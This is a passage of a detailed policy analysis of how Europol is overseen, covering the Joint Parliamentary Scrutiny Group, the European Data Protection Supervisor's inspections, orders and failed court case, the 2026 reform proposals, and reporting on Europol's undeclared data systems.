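In 2022 the EU gave Europol wider powers to process large data sets and to receive data from private companies. It also gave the group some new rights. Two members may now attend Management Board meetings as non-voting observers, one from the European Parliament and one from the parliament of the country holding the Council presidency. This formalized an existing practice. Oana Florea, who led the Romanian delegation, had attended a board meeting in May 2019. That September she told the group that budget limits had forced Europol to drop or postpone important projects, and that the list had alarmed the board's members. Her report gave the group an account of the board's concerns that did not come from Europol's management.

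The amendments also let the group make non-binding recommendations to Europol and expanded the information that Europol must send it each year. The agency now reports how often it handled data about people outside the usual legal categories, which include suspects, witnesses and victims. It also reports on transfers of data to other countries, data exchanged with private companies, research projects and its use of especially sensitive personal data.

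These figures are useful because they let members see trends and ask about them. The illustrative cases that accompany some of the figures are less useful. The law requires Europol to give examples "demonstrating why" the processing was necessary and proportionate, so the agency selects the cases and must select ones that support its position, and members have no way to ask for a doubtful one.

The third addition was the Consultative Forum, a panel that gives the group independent advice on fundamental rights. Article 52a requires the group to establish the Forum and decide its membership, its working methods and how it receives information. The Forum advises the group on request, and Europol's executive director may also consult it. The article does not give the Forum a right to documents or the power to open its own inquiries.

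The group took more than three years to appoint the Forum's ten members. According to the European Parliament's *The 17th meeting of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG) on Europol*, it did so at that meeting, in late 2025. The group also discussed data protection and the police use of AI with the data protection supervisor and with Europol's own data protection and fundamental rights officers. Two sessions were labelled as scrutiny, but neither was chiefly about Europol's conduct. One covered organised environmental crime, and the other covered obstacles to police access to data, including encryption.

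### Weak watchdog or model?

Kreilinger called the 2017 compromise on the group's design promising and thought the group could become a blueprint for other EU bodies, but he also found that the compromise did not give it enough "teeth". He pointed out that the European Parliament has budget powers and a right to closed information, while the group has neither. He also noted that between 2006 and 2015 the Parliament's committees put Europol on their agendas 578 times and its members asked 335 written questions about the agency, a level of activity that a group meeting twice a year cannot match. He therefore wanted the group to complement the Parliament's civil liberties committee, with a secretariat to build up expertise and a smaller working core.

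Nearly nine years later, Fasone and colleagues call the group a "successful blueprint" for cooperation between parliaments. They wrote for the Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party. To support their view, they cite the group's firm legal basis, narrow mandate, formal right to ask questions and observers on the board. They also report that the number of questions has risen steadily since 2018, but give no figures. They suggest the same model could work for Frontex.

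They also list serious limits. National delegations change members quickly, although the group's rules ask parliaments to consider expertise and continuity, and many parliaments send fewer people than they could. The group does not approve conclusions in the full sense. They add that the group does not yet provide joint scrutiny, because national parliaments lag well behind the European Parliament. They cite Tacea and Trauner, who found that national legislatures did little at home to follow up the group's work.

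The two assessments differ mainly in what they compare the group with. Fasone and colleagues measure it against the EU's other gatherings of national and European legislators, such as the conferences on foreign policy and economic governance, which they describe as oversized and unfocused. By that standard the group does well, since Europol's leaders must attend and answer questions. But nearly all their evidence concerns what the rules allow. They cite no case in which a question from the group made Europol change a practice, delete data or disclose something it wanted to withhold, and a body that oversees a police agency needs such results.

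The group's main strength is publicity. It sees little information, cannot investigate and cannot give orders, but it hears most of its evidence in public. This makes it a useful place for a regulator with real access to Europol to report problems that the group is unlikely to discover itself.

### The Commission's 2026 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 24 June, would make Europol much larger, adding about €1.05 billion in resources. It would not increase spending on the agency's governance, and most of its chapter on parliamentary scrutiny repeats the current text. The same people would have to appear before the group, its recommendations would remain non-binding, and its requests for other documents would still fall under the public access law.

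The group would gain most from Article 117. At present only the European Parliament may see sensitive non-classified information. The new article would extend access to the group, but only "upon the European Parliament's request". National members could then read some closed material for the first time, but they could not request it themselves. Europol and the Parliament would work out the details without the national parliaments. Under this rule, members of the group could perhaps have read Breyer's letter if it was only sensitive, but not if it was classified.

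The proposal would not change access to classified information in substance. Access would remain with the European Parliament. The present text ties it to the March 2014 agreement with the Council, while the proposal refers to the "applicable" agreement, so a later agreement could loosen or tighten the conditions without an amendment to the Europol regulation. Whoever supplies data would also retain control over it, so suppliers would keep their veto.

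The list of annual information would change in ways that are easy to miss:

- Europol now reports its use of data on people outside the usual categories only where the data supports a specific investigation. The new duty would cover all such cases. The number could be far larger, because the proposal would also turn this kind of processing from an exception into an ordinary part of Europol's work.
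- Europol must now break down its transfers of personal data abroad by legal basis and, for transfers that the executive director authorises case by case, name the countries and state how long the authorisation lasted. The proposal asks only for information about transfers and the number of authorised cases.
- Europol would no longer report how often it used temporary processing, a procedure for sorting data whose status is unclear.

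The second change would make it harder for the group to question Europol's data transfers. A legislator who knows that Europol sent data to a certain country can ask why, but one who sees only a total would not know which country to ask about.

The European Parliament would gain a non-voting member on the Management Board. The group would keep its two observers on the present terms: the board invites them to two ordinary meetings a year to discuss a set list of topics, such as the budget and the annual report. Florea's account suggests a permanent seat would be worth having. The seat would also widen the gap between the European Parliament and its national partners, which Fasone and colleagues saw as a weakness.

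The parliamentary scrutiny chapter of the Commission's proposal contains no article on the Consultative Forum. The Commission made the proposal less than a year after the group appointed the Forum's members. If the text passed in this form, the group would no longer be required to maintain the Forum, though the group might keep it going under its own rules. Europol would still have an internal fundamental rights officer, but that officer reports to the executive director, whereas the group chose the Forum's members.

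The Council received the proposal on 25 June 2026. The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text. Last time this took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in March 2013 to adoption in May 2016. The European Parliament's *EUROPOL regulation* page lists parliamentary scrutiny among the main issues in those talks. In the new talks, the European Parliament could push to restore the Forum or to let national members request documents themselves, although the second change would mean sharing a privilege that it now holds alone.

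## The data protection supervisor's powers over Europol

Officials from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) told the joint group about the bank data programme in 2019. The name refers to both the office and its head, currently Wojciech Wiewiórowski. Unlike the legislators in the group, the EDPS can read Europol's databases, enter its buildings and order it to delete data. Europol must obey these orders, but in 2022 the EU's legislators changed the law on which one order was based.

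### What the EDPS can see and order

The EDPS may obtain all the personal data that Europol holds and any other information it needs for an inquiry. It may also enter any premises where it has reasonable grounds to think that Europol handles such data. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed rules for all the EU's police and justice agencies, modelled on Europol's. The proposal's access clause makes no exception for files whose supplier objects. EDPS staff must keep what they read confidential. The EDPS inspected the bank data programme despite the American objections that kept the Ombudsman out.

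The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) can use its access to Europol's files only to check how Europol treats personal data. It can ask why someone's name is in a file, but its mandate does not cover whether Europol backed the right investigations or spent its budget well.

The EDPS learns about Europol's work through routine inspections and in two other ways, one of which is prior consultation. When Europol plans a kind of data processing that carries a high risk for people, it must describe the plan to the EDPS and wait a set time for written advice. The procedure covers only the systems that Europol submits. The EDPS gave such advice on Europol's facial recognition system, and inspectors later checked whether Europol had followed it.

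Anyone who thinks Europol has mishandled their data can also ask the EDPS to investigate, and it must tell them the outcome within a reasonable time. This partly offsets the weakness of relying on complaints to oversee a secret agency, because the EDPS can inspect Europol's database and the complainant does not have to prove that a file exists. People still have to suspect something before they complain.

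When the EDPS finds a breach, it can choose from these measures:

| Measure | What it means for Europol |
|---|---|
| Warning or admonishment | A formal reprimand |
| Order to grant a personal request | Europol must, for example, show or correct data after wrongly refusing to |
| Compliance order | Europol must bring its processing into line with the law, if necessary in a set way and by a set date |
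| Order to correct, restrict or erase data | Europol must also notify those to whom it disclosed the data |
| Suspension of data flows | Europol must stop sending data to a particular recipient |
| Temporary or definitive ban | Europol must stop the unlawful processing |
| Fine | Possible only if Europol disobeys one of the orders above |

The EDPS has complained that it has a mild sanction and a drastic one, with nothing in between. An admonishment may change nothing. A ban or a large deletion order can take away data that police in several countries are using in live cases, so the EDPS has reason to hesitate before issuing one. The table lists several intermediate powers, some of which, including compliance orders and fines, have applied to Europol only since 2022. But the EDPS cannot fine Europol for the breach itself. If Europol made an unlawful transfer last year and has since stopped,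 there may be little left to order, which leaves the EDPS with an admonishment.

### What the public learns from an inspection

In July 2025 EDPS inspectors spent two days at Europol's headquarters in The Hague, seven weeks after announcing their visit. They examined Europol's use of the Schengen Information System (a shared European database of police alerts), its facial recognition system, its transfers of personal data outside the EU, and its exchanges of data with private companies. The EDPS published a redacted summary of the results.

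The findings on facial recognition are the most specific. Trained staff review the matches, and the inspectors had no particular concerns about that step. But Europol was still running an older system alongside the new one, so it was giving investigators leads based on an outdated model and images below its own quality standard. The new system also returned 50 candidates for every search. The EDPS had earlier advised Europol to set a minimum score or cap the list, because otherwise even a search for someone who is not in the database produces 50 faces.

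The inspectors also found gaps in the system's logs, the automatic records of who did what:

- The logs did not record how closely each face matched or in what order the system had listed the candidates.
- By default, one logging system kept only the latest 250,000 entries, when it should have covered three years.
- Europol could not show a trail of logs for the deletion of facial images after their storage period had ended.

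These gaps limit the EDPS as much as they limit Europol, because even an inspector with full access can read only the records that exist. If an officer picked the thirty-eighth face on a list two years ago, it may be impossible to tell from the logs.

The inspectors criticised Europol's definition of a transfer abroad because it left out cases where an outside body has direct access to Europol's databases. If such access exists, any transfer figures based on this definition are too low, including those Europol gives the joint group. The inspectors also found that Europol had not fully implemented its rules for private companies' data and did not report all exchanges of such data to its Management Board.

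The summary contains useful criticism of a kind that the joint group has not produced, but it gives only the number of recommendations, 29, and not their wording. It describes the facial images still awaiting migration only as "a sizeable number", and it omits how many searches Europol ran and how many produced a false lead. The names of the facial recognition systems are blacked out, though Europol had named similar tools to Breyer in 2021, so it is not obvious what harm naming such products would do.

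The EDPS chose the four subjects based on recent developments at Europol and the risks to people's rights. An inspection planned this way can test a known system thoroughly, but it is poorly suited to finding undeclared ones such as the Computer Forensics Network or a system nicknamed the "Pressure Cooker".

### The dispute over large datasets

Police who seize a phone or server often send Europol a copy of everything on it. The copy may contain details of hundreds of people who once wrote to the owner and have no known link to a crime. Under the 2016 regulation, Europol could process data only about listed categories of people. It had to analyse the data before it could sort people into those categories, and the regulation set no time limit for doing so.

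In April 2019 the EDPS opened an inquiry into this practice on its own initiative. It concluded that Europol was breaking the regulation and admonished the agency on 17 September 2020. Europol replied with an action plan under which it would go on storing unsorted datasets. On 3 January 2022 the EDPS decided that the plan did not remedy the breach. It ordered Europol to sort any dataset that arrived from 4 January onwards within six months of receiving it, and the datasets it already held within twelve months. Europol had to erase whatever it had not sorted by these deadlines.

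The six-month limit was the EDPS's interpretation of the law. The regulation did not specify a limit, so the EDPS took one from a rule on temporary processing. Europol could have challenged this in court but did not, and the order became final.

The EU was already revising the Europol regulation, based on a Commission proposal from December 2020. Campos Sánchez-Bordona (2025), in *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 8 May 2025*, traced how the order entered those talks. An Advocate General advises the Court of Justice on how to decide a case. According to a Council paper of 24 January 2022, the order "confirms the need for a rapid adoption of the regulation". The French presidency of the Council had proposed a new article to clarify the status of data that Europol already held. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council added the new rules on 1 February, four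 weeks after the order. The EDPS could not have commented on these rules in its opinion on the original proposal, which it had given in 2021.

Regulation 2022/991 took effect on 28 June 2022. Its Articles 74a and 74b gave Europol 18 months, with a possible extension, to sort the data it held on that date. This moved the deadline from January 2023 to about the end of 2023 or later. The articles also set out how Europol could get authorisation to use older data about people outside the listed categories to support a continuing investigation.

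In July the EDPS asked Europol whether it was still carrying out the January order. Europol replied in August that it was following certain points, but could not yet comment on the position at 3 January 2023, when the EDPS's deadline for old data would expire.

### The court case

In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the two articles, arguing that they "seriously undermine legal certainty for individuals' personal data" and threatened its independence (Agence Europe, *Retroactive data processing, European Data Protection Supervisor challenges Europol's new mandate*). The defendants were the Parliament and the Council, which had passed the articles, so Parliament was defending a law that loosened the rules for an agency it is supposed to scrutinise.

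The courts never reached that argument, because they first had to decide whether the EDPS was allowed to sue. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission may challenge any EU law. The Court of Auditors, the European Central Bank and the Committee of the Regions may sue to protect their own prerogatives. Everyone else must show that the law concerns them directly and individually, which is hard to do.

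The EDPS is in none of the privileged groups, so it relied on a 1990 judgment in which the Court of Justice let the Parliament sue. At the time, the treaties gave the Parliament no right to bring this kind of case, but the Court allowed it because the Parliament had no other reliable way to defend its role against other institutions. The EDPS claimed the same protection for its independence, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. As a fallback, it argued that the articles concerned it directly and individually.

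The General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible in September 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023), the judges held that the articles did not directly affect the supervisor's legal situation, because they changed the law that the EDPS enforces but not its powers to enforce it, and left Europol some choice about whether to go on processing the data. The judges saw no gap of the kind that had helped the Parliament in 1990, because the EDPS could use the ordinary route open to everyone else, but they found that it did not meet the conditions for that route.

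On appeal, the EDPS argued that a regulator that expects legislators to reverse its decisions may start to make only decisions they will accept, a risk it called "anticipatory obedience". It said it would not have objected if the new rules had applied only to the future.

The Council answered that if the EDPS won, it could challenge any data protection law, and such laws would become hard to amend. The Commission feared that every other EU body could claim the same right. The Parliament argued that legislators had simply used their power to change the law. The Parliament's argument is convincing because the EDPS had filled a gap in the regulation by analogy, and legislators may fill such a gap differently. It is less convincing for data that a final order already covered.

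Campos Sánchez-Bordona agreed with the institutions that the EDPS had no privileged right to sue. But he thought it met the ordinary test for standing, because the articles were a "tailored" response to a single EDPS decision and Europol's August letter showed that the agency was no longer carrying out part of that decision. He recommended sending the case back to the General Court for a ruling on the substance, but did not predict that the EDPS would win there. He wrote that legislators do not generally infringe a regulator's independence by changing the rules it applies.

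On 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice rejected that advice and dismissed the appeal. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, reported that the judges did not regard the EDPS as a constitutional body. Alexandersson (2026) gave the fullest account in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* ("EU ruling makes the EU's data protection authority meaningless"). He explained that the EDPS had to show a direct effect on its own legal position and failed to do so because it had formally lost no powers. He objected that this missed the point of the case, which was that the amendment had left an earlier decision without effect.

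The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) can still inspect Europol and issue orders, so the title goes too far. But the EDPS has no way to defend an order against the legislators who wrote the law it is based on.

The judgment left open whether Articles 74a and 74b are lawful, and whether Europol's continued use of the old data respects fundamental rights. Someone whose data Europol kept could perhaps raise these questions in their own case. The EDPS might also get an answer if it made a new order about the same data and Europol challenged it.

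### The 2026 proposals

In June 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to the general data protection rules for EU bodies and a new Europol regulation. Both proposals affect the EDPS.

The amendment to the general rules would replace the EDPS's powers in the separate laws on Europol, Eurojust and the European Public Prosecutor's Office with a single list. The EDPS's powers over Europol would change little, but its powers over Frontex would change more because Frontex's founding law does not regulate how the EDPS supervises its operational data. The amendment would also forbid agencies to modify their logs, which is an improvement but would not help where a system overwrites its log after 250,000 entries.

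Other parts would give the EDPS less information. Agencies would have to tell it about a data breach only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72. An agency could also refuse a request for personal data if it showed that the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Campaigners and journalists who use such requests to find out what an agency does could be refused on this ground.

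The EDPS responded in Opinion 17/2026, published on 13 August. In a statement that Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, republished as *A coherent data protection framework for EU Justice and Home Affairs agencies* (2026), it welcomed a single set of rules but found they needed further improvement to achieve their aims. Wiewiórowski said that this depended on "effective supervision and enforcement".

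The Europol proposal would go further and largely remove the rule behind the 2022 order. Europol would have to distinguish between categories of people only "where applicable and as far as possible". It could process data on anyone outside the categories if this was necessary and proportionate for its tasks. It would have to keep such data separate, tell its own Data Protection Officer about it, and delete it once it had served its purpose.

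Under the proposal's general storage rule, Europol would review every three years whether it still needed a person's data. It could renew storage each time if it recorded its reasons, and the article sets no maximum storage period. For especially sensitive data, it would have to inform the EDPS after five years. The EDPS had allowed six months for sorting a new dataset.

Prior consultation would also change. The EDPS would have eight weeks to give written advice, with no extension, and Europol could go ahead if it received none in that time. If Europol judged processing to be particularly urgent, to counter an immediate threat or protect someone's vital interests, it could start before getting advice. It would have to notify the EDPS first, send the remaining information within four weeks and adjust the processing afterwards if the EDPS advised it to. Europol's executive director would authorise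 research projects, including the development of AI. Europol would have to inform the EDPS beforehand only about a new type of project that Europol itself thought posed a significant risk.

EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* argues that these changes shift oversight to an internal officer who lacks independence and powers. The criticism is partly fair. The Data Protection Officer would be a Europol staff member on a renewable four-year term, and Europol's Management Board would write the rules on the officer's dismissal. However, the officer would report to the board, not the executive director. If neither the director nor the board corrected a breach, the officer would have to refer it to the EDPS, which would therefore learn of it only after Europol had had two chances to correct it.

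The European Commission argues that the current rules do not fit the data that police now collect. Most datasets reach Europol unstructured, and analysts may not see that a person matters until a new lead turns up in another country. The Commission calls the sorting rules a "key operational bottleneck" and points out that other EU agencies already work under the looser wording. It consulted Europol, national police chiefs and others on the reform, and participants named legal and procedural limits on data processing among the main obstacles to Europol's work.

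The point about late leads is the strongest part of this case, because a six-month deadline can force Europol to delete evidence before anyone could have recognised its value. But the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any data indefinitely, so it does not show where the limit should be.

The Commission also cites its own review of the 2022 powers, which found no evidence of harm to fundamental rights and credited the safeguards. The same review found that complex data protection procedures slow the use of new tools. If the safeguards explain the good record, that record is weak support for loosening them. The record is also limited. In July 2025 the inspectors found that Europol had not fully implemented its rules on company data and had never used one of its new grounds for transfers abroad.

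Opinion 18/2026, on the Europol proposal, also came out in August. Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reported that the EDPS supports a stronger Europol but wants stricter limits on why and how long the agency keeps data, clear criteria for when processing is necessary, and clearer rules on access to its systems and their supervision. "We cannot sacrifice fundamental rights in pursuit of security," Wiewiórowski said.

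The opinions do not bind the Parliament or the Council. If the Parliament and the Council adopt the Europol proposal unchanged, the EDPS could seek its annulment in Court only by meeting the test it failed in November. It might have a better argument this time about prior consultation, because the new limits would restrict its own role, but it would also have to show that those limits concern it individually.

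## Europol's undeclared computer systems and how they came to light

The EDPS has a legal right to read any personal data that Europol holds, but it can inspect only the systems it knows about. It took over supervision of Europol in May 2017, but almost two years passed before Europol told it that nearly all the agency's operational data was on a network built for a narrower purpose. The EDPS says it first came across the name of another system, the "Pressure Cooker", in 2022.

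Most of the public evidence comes from an investigation that Correctiv, a German newsroom, published on 5 May 2026 with the Greek outlet Solomon and the British magazine Computer Weekly. The reporters used leaked emails, internal documents that Europol released under freedom-of-information rules, and interviews with former officials who spoke anonymously. Europol disputes much of what these officials said.

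### A forensic store that became the main system

Europol set up the Computer Forensic Network in 2012 for files that its ordinary systems could not handle because the files were too large, came in awkward formats or might contain malware. Staff were supposed to load a copy of a seized phone or server, filter it and link the relevant parts to an investigation. They were supposed to do the analysis in other systems with stricter controls.

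The network's role grew after November 2015, when attackers killed 130 people in Paris. Europol formed a task force called Fraternité, and national police forces sent it phone records, intelligence reports and travel information, much of which went into the forensic network. Some of the phone records belonged to people who had only been near the Bataclan, the concert hall the attackers targeted. Rob Wainwright, then Europol's director, later called this "the moment where we had to deliver". According to former officials, operations staff added storage and computing power outside the normal procedures and built new analysis tools on the network.

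Under Europol's written policy, its cybercrime centre and IT department ran the network together, but five former officials said the cybercrime centre took control of it in practice. Europol expected a project with the software company Palantir to provide an alternative, but the project collapsed in 2017. By then, the agency depended on the network too heavily to drop it.

### The internal warnings of 2019

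On 15 February 2019 Daniel Drewer, Europol's data protection officer, sent a five-page note to the three deputy executive directors. He had found that the forensic network held 99% of Europol's operational data, without the basic safeguards that applied elsewhere. According to the investigation, the network held at least two petabytes (two million gigabytes), almost 420 times as much as the main criminal database. Manaud, in *Europol accused of exploiting secret databases in breach of European privacy laws*, attributes this figure to former officials, but it is consistent with Drewer's 99%.

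Volume probably exaggerates the imbalance, since a full copy of one phone takes far more space than a typed record, but the gap was still large when Drewer counted records. He had time to review only some of Europol's analysis projects, and those alone had nearly 25 million records on the forensic network, compared with 1.2 million in the main system. He concluded that the network had become the "environment of choice for all possible forms of crime analysis".

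Drewer also noticed that many users appeared to have administrator rights, which suggested that some projects had started without the required risk assessment or the EDPS's approval. Nobody had consulted his office about using the network for non-forensic work, except in the case of Fraternité. He warned that the EDPS might ban the processing, which could "factually come close to a complete shutdown of operational business at Europol".

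The note led Europol to set up a task force to assess the network's security. The task force listed 32 problems, nine of them severe. Users could install any software they liked, nobody managed passwords properly, and the network kept no adequate record of what administrators did. The task force concluded that Europol would have to abandon the network and build a new one. Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering at University College London, reviewed the list for Computer Weekly and agreed with the ratings. He said he would expect few, if any, severe problems in a system that important.

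Catherine De Bolle, Wainwright's successor, told the EDPS about Drewer's findings on 1 April 2019, six weeks after his note. Her decision to report them prompted the EDPS to open an inquiry, formally on its own initiative. That inquiry led to the 2020 admonishment and the 2022 deletion order.

### Why nobody can replace a missing log

Inspectors need logs to find out what people did with data before an inspection. If an analyst had searched the Bataclan phone records for a bystander's name in 2017 and copied the result into an unrelated investigation, and the network had recorded neither step, an inspector in 2019 would have found the phone records intact and no sign of misuse. Even if the bystander had complained, the inspector could not have said whether anyone had searched for their name. Europol could then have switched on full logging, but that would not have recovered anything from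 2017.

The independent forensics expert Peter Sommer pointed out that administrators can also change or delete the logs. Even a log that looks complete is therefore weak evidence unless Europol keeps it where administrators cannot reach it, and the task force had also found "insufficient protection of log information". Missing logs can weaken police cases too. Murdoch warned that data could lose its value as evidence in court if someone had altered it without authorisation.

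The problem continued after the inquiry ended. In late 2023, more than four years after De Bolle's disclosure, the EDPS found that it still could not always tell whether anyone had opened or changed particular personal data. A spokesperson told the reporters that investigators could only "infer" this.

In February 2026 the EDPS told the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group that it would stop monitoring the network, although Europol had not carried out 15 of the EDPS's 150 recommendations. According to the Dutch parliament's official report of the meeting in Nicosia, *Verslag van een interparlementaire conferentie* (Staten-Generaal, 2026), Wiewiórowski's reasons were that the matters dated from 2017 to 2019, some had been under discussion for ten years, and Europol had followed about 90% of the recommendations.

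A compliance rate gives every recommendation the same weight, but the EDPS described the 15 that remained, which included core security safeguards, as concerning "issues of particular importance". Jürgen Ebner, then Europol's deputy director, told the group that the unresolved points lay in the basic architecture of Europol's IT and that the agency could perhaps fix them only with substantial new investment in the next EU budget. If Ebner was right, repeating the recommendations would have achieved little, and the stronger measure open to the EDPS was the ban Drewer had feared.

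The group did not press the matter, as far as the Dutch report shows. The only question the report records from that session was about the effect of planned changes to EU law on AI. The Dutch parliament had sent officials to the meeting but no legislators.

### The Pressure Cooker

Europol's Internet Referral Unit, which works on terrorism online, set up a pilot system to collect open data from the internet. It did so without the IT department, which was planning an official system for the same purpose called the Internet Facing Operational Environment. The unit gave its own version the same name.

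In a 2019 email that reporters obtained, the unit's head asked the IT department for urgent support. The department refused, replying that the system the unit called by the official name was "an environment prepared in emergency mode" under a "Pressure Cooker agreement", and that the unit managed all of it. On 5 October 2022 another member of staff emailed senior officials to warn that the EDPS might soon learn of the "irregular situation". The staff member added that the IT department had urged them several times to replace the Pressure Cooker with a properly designed system, but other projects usually took priority.

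The EDPS says nobody told it about the Pressure Cooker during the inquiry it began in April 2019. It first came across the name in Europol's IT work plan for 2022, where the term was shorthand for a proposed interim environment. A reader of the plan would think the system had yet to be built, but according to one former official, it had been running for years.

The same official said that the EDPS missed the Pressure Cooker while investigating a complaint against Europol. Frank van der Linde, a Dutch activist, complained to the EDPS in 2020 after Europol refused to show him his data. According to EDRi's *Rather delete than comply*, the EDPS found that Europol had deleted data to avoid giving it to him, and on 8 September 2022 ordered the agency to grant access. The former official claimed that van der Linde's data had also passed through the Pressure Cooker, and that the inspectors had examined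 only Europol's formal databases. If this is true, the EDPS investigated his case for two years without finding the system. The warning email came less than a month after the EDPS's decision.

A former senior official explained how that could happen. He said an inspection was "a polite conversation", not a raid in which IT experts monitor systems and seize servers. That understates how thorough some inspections are, since the one in July 2025 produced detailed findings about missing log entries. But the inspectors had chosen its subjects in advance, based on what they already knew about Europol. The EDPS (2024) cited its "first hand understanding" of Europol's data processing environments in a speech to the joint group, but it could only have had that understanding of environments Europol had shown it.

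In October 2025 Europol consulted the EDPS about a planned tool called the Quick Response Area, part of its internet-facing environment. The EDPS replied that the tool risked becoming "a full-fledged parallel environment to Europol's regular operational environment", and told the reporters it saw a danger of "fishing expeditions" for data on people with no link to an investigation. A former high-ranking official said the tool was not new and that Europol was trying to regularise the Pressure Cooker.

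### Europol's denial

Europol says that it reported its operational systems to the EDPS transparently and that any claim that it "kept hidden" information misrepresents the facts. It describes the forensic network as a regulated and necessary environment for large or technically difficult data. It says that a policy in force since 2012 set rules on user access and logging, and that only authorised staff could use the network. Europol also says that it disclosed the network's shortcomings itself in 2019, that De Bolle and Drewer had a "very constructive" meeting with the EDPS, and that it has been replacing the network since.

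Europol says "Pressure Cooker" is simply its internal name for the Internet Facing Operational Environment, which it says operates lawfully. It says staff collect and sort public material there, such as terrorist content, before moving it into the main systems. It calls the risks that the EDPS identified in the Quick Response Area a "normal" part of prior consultation, and denies collecting data unrelated to criminal investigations. Wainwright said he did not recall specific discussions of the matter, but did recall working closely with Drewer on strong data protection. De Bolle, whose term had ended on 1 May 2026, declined an interview.

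| Claim | Evidence | Europol's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The forensic network held 99% of operational data in 2019 | Drewer's note, which Europol released on request | It told the EDPS in 2019 and has been replacing the network |
| The network lacked basic access controls and logs | The task force's security reports, also released on request | The 2012 policy covered access and logging |
| The cybercrime centre took the network over | Five unnamed former officials | The centre and the IT department managed it jointly |
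| The Pressure Cooker ran outside the IT department's control | Leaked emails from 2019 and 2022 | The name refers to a lawful, declared environment |
| Europol hid the Pressure Cooker from the EDPS | Unnamed former officials; the 2022 email shows that staff expected the EDPS to find out | It reported its systems transparently |
| Inspectors missed it in the van der Linde case | One unnamed former official | A general denial of concealment |
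| The Quick Response Area is the Pressure Cooker under a new name | One unnamed former official | It updated existing components, so it had to consult the EDPS |

Europol's defence of the forensic network is good for the period from April 2019 onwards. It had named the network to Patrick Breyer in 2021, so its existence was no longer secret when the reporters wrote about it, though its scale still was. The defence is weaker for the years before 2019. A policy that requires logging does not show that logging took place, and Europol's own task force found that it largely had not.

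The statement about the Pressure Cooker may be literally true but misleading. The Internet Referral Unit did call its pilot the Internet Facing Operational Environment, but the IT department told the unit in writing that the official project of that name was something different. A regulator who heard only the shared name would have had no reason to suspect that there were two systems. The emails do not prove that anyone intended this confusion, and the allegation of deliberate concealment rests mainly on anonymous testimony.

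### How the facts came out

Drewer, who worked inside Europol, brought the scale of the forensic network to light. The case offers some support for the European Commission's 2026 proposal, which would leave more of the checking to the officer in his position. He wrote a blunt note, and the EDPS had his findings within seven weeks. But the network was seven years old by then, and operations staff had been bypassing both his office and the EDPS.

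The public had to wait longer, until reporters obtained Drewer's note and the security reports through freedom-of-information requests. Such requests work best when the requester already knows what to ask for, and an agency can refuse them. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry because Europol would not release another note by its data protection office, about exchanges of personal data with Frontex (European Ombudsman, *The European Union Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation's (Europol) refusal*, 2026).

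The reporters' evidence that the Pressure Cooker was a separate system came from leaked emails and former staff. IT staff had known about it since at least 2019 and had complained to their managers, so an inspector who interviewed them in private might have learned of it years before the press did. Inspectors could also compare Europol's storage purchases with its list of declared systems, or scan the network for undeclared machines. The EDPS already has the legal powers for such checks, but they would require more technical staff and shorter notice than the July 2025 inspection.

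### After the investigation

Wiewiórowski appeared before the European Parliament's civil liberties committee two days after the articles were published. According to Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over shadow IT*, he said the articles contained new points and accusations that the EDPS would follow up. He confirmed that the 2020 and 2022 decisions concerned some of the same platforms, and said it would be a mistake to enlarge Europol without increasing oversight.

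According to Manaud, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, complained that nobody had told the joint group about the shortcomings. But the group had heard in February that the EDPS was closing old files with some recommendations unmet. Without Drewer's figures, which were not public, members could not have seen why those files mattered.

Later in May, 19 members of the European Parliament wrote to three European commissioners. They asked whether the Commission would widen the EDPS's powers over Europol and Frontex and how it would hold senior officials to account. They also urged the Commission to consider withholding part of Europol's budget until the agency complied with the law, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol’s shadow IT*. The Parliament can put pressure on Europol through its budget, which the EDPS cannot do. But the 19 signatories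 are a small fraction of the Parliament, and a July 2025 letter from 41 members about cooperation between Europol and Frontex still had no reply. On 24 June the Commission proposed its new Europol regulation, which would double the agency's staff, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*.

On 7 July the campaign group Front-LEX filed a complaint with the EDPS on behalf of van der Linde, David Yambio and Natalie Gruber, an Austrian human rights defender. It asked the EDPS to ban all of Europol's unlawful parallel systems and threatened to go to the Court of Justice if the EDPS did not respond within three months. It also accused the EDPS of failing to investigate properly when Europol consulted it about a "future" system that, in the group's view, already existed.

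None of the three can prove that their data was in a parallel system. Front-LEX relies on *Hamoudi*, a 2025 judgment against Frontex in which the Court of Justice accepted initial evidence from an asylum seeker because the agency was likely to hold the rest. Iftach Cohen, the group's co-director, argues that judges must order an institution to disclose evidence when only the institution has it. Such an order would help with files that Europol kept, but Europol cannot produce logs that it never made. Claimants also struggle to get a hearing. Statewatch's *Europol silences critics with expensive private law firm* counted 11 cases that individuals had brought against Europol since 2023, of which judges had admitted one.

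Oren (2026), in *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures*, reported on 6 November that the EDPS had begun a new fact-finding inquiry into the forensic network and the Pressure Cooker to decide whether to take further action. The EDPS has not established any new violation, and Europol rejects the allegations. For the years without reliable logs, the inquiry may have to depend on testimony, including from former officials who have so far spoken to reporters only anonymously.

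## Secure reading rooms in the European Parliament

Legislators usually have to request a particular document, whereas an inspector can search an agency's computers. If the request is approved, they read the document in a secure reading room, which is guarded and where approved people may not copy or remove what they read. Members of the European Parliament have read trade proposals and vaccine contracts this way. Who may request a document depends on which institution holds it, because Parliament made separate agreements with these institutions.

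| Agreement | Secrets it covers | Who in Parliament may ask |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, with the Council | Security and defence | The President or the chair of the foreign affairs committee |
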